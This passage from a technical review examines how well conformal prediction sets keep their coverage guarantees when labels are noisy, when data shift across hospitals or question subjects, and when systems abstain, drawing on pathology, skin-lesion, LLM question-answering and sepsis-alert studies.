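coverage of recorded labels = (1 − β) × coverage of true labels + β × (average set size)/K.

The second term follows because a random label falls in a set with probability equal to the set's share of all labels. Suppose there are ten classes, β is 10%, and the sets cover 90% of recorded labels with an average of two labels each. Coverage of the true labels is then (0.90 − 0.02)/0.9, or 97.8%. We can lower the threshold until this figure falls to the target. *Adaptive conformal classification with noisy labels* (2023) reports that a correction for label errors gave smaller sets with valid coverage on CIFAR-10H, where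 standard sets were too conservative.

The correction needs a known error rate. *Conformal Prediction of Classifiers with Many Classes based on Noisy Labels* (2025) extends it to errors that are more common between some classes than others, but still assumes that the errors depend only on the true label, not on the image. Experts who all overlook the same faint tumours break this assumption. If they mislabel a tenth of the calibration images this way and the classifier makes the same mistake, the sets for all these images contain the wrong label and miss the true one, so a measured coverage of 90% means a true coverage of only 80%.

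### Retrospective tests at other hospitals

Olsson, Kartasalo and colleagues (2022), in *Estimating diagnostic uncertainty in artificial intelligence assisted pathology using conformal prediction*, applied conformal prediction to prostate biopsies from a Swedish screening trial. They calibrated on 837 biopsies, with separate thresholds for benign tissue and cancer and a target coverage of 99.9%. On 794 biopsies from the same laboratory and scanners, the prediction sets missed the true label once. They contained both labels for 175 biopsies (22%), which a pathologist would have to examine. Without conformal prediction, the same system gave every biopsy a single label and made 14 errors.

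The 99.9% coverage target was stricter than the calibration set could support. With the usual correction for sample size, that guarantee needs at least 999 examples of each class, and Olsson and colleagues had 471 benign biopsies and 366 with cancer. They describe the p-value without the correction. If they computed it as described, the theory supports about 99.8% coverage for benign tissue and 99.7% for cancer, which is still a very low error rate.

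The guarantee did not carry over to other equipment or hospitals. Error rates differed from the permitted levels for 449 slides from a different scanner, 330 from another laboratory and scanner in Stockholm, and 1,220 from a hospital in Stavanger, Norway. In the scanner test, the researchers digitised the same slides on both machines, which isolates the scanner's effect well. A statistical test could detect the three changes with samples of 49, 10 and 12 slides respectively, so a hospital might notice the problem early.

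Unusual tissue was a problem too. The sets missed three true labels on 179 biopsies with rare forms of benign or cancerous tissue, compared with 44 errors without conformal prediction, but 80% of cases needed human review. Two of the three misses came from the six biopsies with Cowper's glands, a benign structure that can resemble cancer.

Mehrtens, Bucher and Brinker (2025), in *Pitfalls of Conformal Predictions for Medical Image Classification*, found similar failures. They trained networks to find tumours in tissue images from three clinics and tested them on images from two others. Coverage missed its target at the new clinics, but recalibrating on 1,000 of their images restored it. Coverage also missed its target when the researchers changed only the class frequencies. On HAM10K, a collection of skin images with seven diagnoses, average coverage was on target with 500 calibration images,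 but coverage was above target for ordinary moles and below target for melanoma and the other five diagnoses.

How far coverage falls on shifted data varies widely. For kidney disease, *Calibration, Uncertainty Communication, and Deployment Readiness in CKD Risk Prediction* (2026) reports that coverage fell from 97% to between 22% and 25% on patients from another database, against a target of 90%. Two of the models still returned a single label for almost every patient, so those confident-looking answers were wrong about three quarters of the time. In *Reliability-Audited Explainable AI for Multi-Class Skin-Lesion Triage* (2026), which used class-wise calibration and the same target, coverage fell only from 90.4% to 84.2% on images from other devices.

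Coverage does not always fall when the data shift. *Posterior Communicating Artery Aneurysm Microsurgery* applied unchanged thresholds to later patients and found 91% to 93% coverage for three outcomes, each measured on 117 to 123 patients. The standard errors are about 2.5 points, so a small drop could have gone unnoticed. *High performance white blood cell classification using ensemble CNNs* (2026) recalibrated on 1,000 images from an outside collection and measured 90.2% coverage on another 1,000, against a target of 90%.

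Even within one hospital, researchers must choose the right unit to treat as exchangeable. *Tuberculosis Screening from Cough Audio* warns that several coughs from one person are not independent. If the system will make predictions for new patients, researchers should therefore calibrate and test it by patient, not by recording.

### Language models that answer questions

A language model that answers multiple-choice questions is a classifier over the options. When calibration and test questions come from the same source, conformal prediction works as usual. *Correctness Coverage Evaluation for Medical Multiple-Choice Question Answering* (2025) found that error rates stayed within their limits on four datasets, with one calibration question for every ten test questions.

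But users may ask about subjects that the calibration set doesn't contain. In *Domain-Shift-Aware Conformal Prediction for Large Language Models*, Lin, Li and colleagues (2025) calibrated LAC on one subject from MMLU, a benchmark of exam questions, and tested it on another. They used a 90% target and tried all 272 ordered pairs of 17 subjects with 16 open models. Every model's coverage fell well below 90% on some pairs, and several models missed the target on more than half. The models, such as Llama 2 and Falcon, are now old. Newer, more accurate models would probably give smaller sets, but their accuracy would not make two subjects exchangeable.

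Their remedy needs unlabelled questions from the new subject. It converts each question into a list of 384 numbers that represents its meaning, and trains a second classifier to tell the two subjects apart. With equal numbers of questions from each subject, if the second classifier gives a calibration question an 80% chance of coming from the new subject, that question gets a weight of 0.8/0.2 = 4. The weighting raised median coverage for all 16 models and made the sets modestly larger. It did not restore the guarantee, because the proven bound on coverage subtracts an amount that depends on how much the score distributions differ between subjects, and measuring that difference requires labels.

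Subjects can also differ greatly in difficulty. In *Mind the Gap*, Testoni and Calixto (2025) measured the accuracy of ten open models on 870 questions from six common medical specialties and 940 from five less common ones. DeepSeek-R1-70B answered 93% of clinical psychology questions correctly, but only 31% of those on speech and language pathology, where guessing would give 25%. High average coverage could hide poor coverage on such a subject. Speech and language pathology supplied 130 of the 940 questions. If prediction sets missed the right answer for 94 of those 130 (72%) and contained it for all the other questions, average coverage over the 940 would still be 90%.

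### Coverage when a system abstains

Many applications act on a prediction only if the prediction set contains a single label, and pass other cases to a person. Average coverage does not limit the error rate among these single-label predictions. Mehrtens and colleagues give an example with two classes and a target of 90%. One system could return the correct single label for 80% of patients, both labels for 10% and only the wrong label for 10%. Another could return both labels for 90% and only the wrong label for 10%. Both have 90% coverage, but every single-label prediction from the second system is wrong.

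The same problem affects language models that may decline to answer. *Geometry-Calibrated Conformal Abstention for Language Models* (2026) distinguishes the probability that a model answers and is wrong from the probability that an answer it gives is right. If a model answers one question in ten and gets half of those wrong, the first probability is only 5%, but only half of the answers users receive are right. The paper argues that the second probability is more useful because users can see whether the model has answered. Mehrtens and colleagues recommend methods that set a confidence cut-off to guarantee accuracy among the answered cases. Those methods may need many more calibration examples, and they too assume that new cases resemble the old ones.

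Abstaining can still help in practice. When Sharma and Dutta kept only sketches whose sets had at most five labels, coverage was 88% for CLIP, with 47% of the images remaining, and 90% for SigLIP, with 74% remaining. Someone else then has to label the hard images, and coverage on the remaining ones isn't guaranteed because the selection changes the population.

### Live use

All of these tests used stored images, records or questions. Olsson and colleagues name the lack of prospective validation as a limitation. None of the studies measured coverage while clinicians or other users relied on the prediction sets.

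The closest evidence from live care comes from *Impact of a deep learning sepsis prediction model on quality of care* (Boussina, Shashikumar and colleagues, 2024). The study examined COMPOSER, a system that warns nurses when a patient may be developing sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Its conformal step compares each patient with earlier cases and marks unfamiliar patients as "indeterminate" instead of raising an alarm. It does not return sets of diagnoses.

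The study covered 6,217 patients with sepsis in two emergency departments in San Diego, 5,065 before the system's introduction and 1,152 in the five months after it. In-hospital mortality after the introduction was 9.5%, compared with a statistical forecast of 11.4% (95% interval 9.8% to 13.0%) without the system. Mortality before the introduction was 10.3%, so more than half of the estimated benefit depends on the forecast rise. The change was significant at only one of the two hospitals, and the researchers did not randomise patients.

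The result concerns the whole system, including the neural network, the alerts and the nurses' responses. Boussina and colleagues did not compare this system with one that lacked the conformal step, or report how often that step wrongly set aside a patient who had sepsis.
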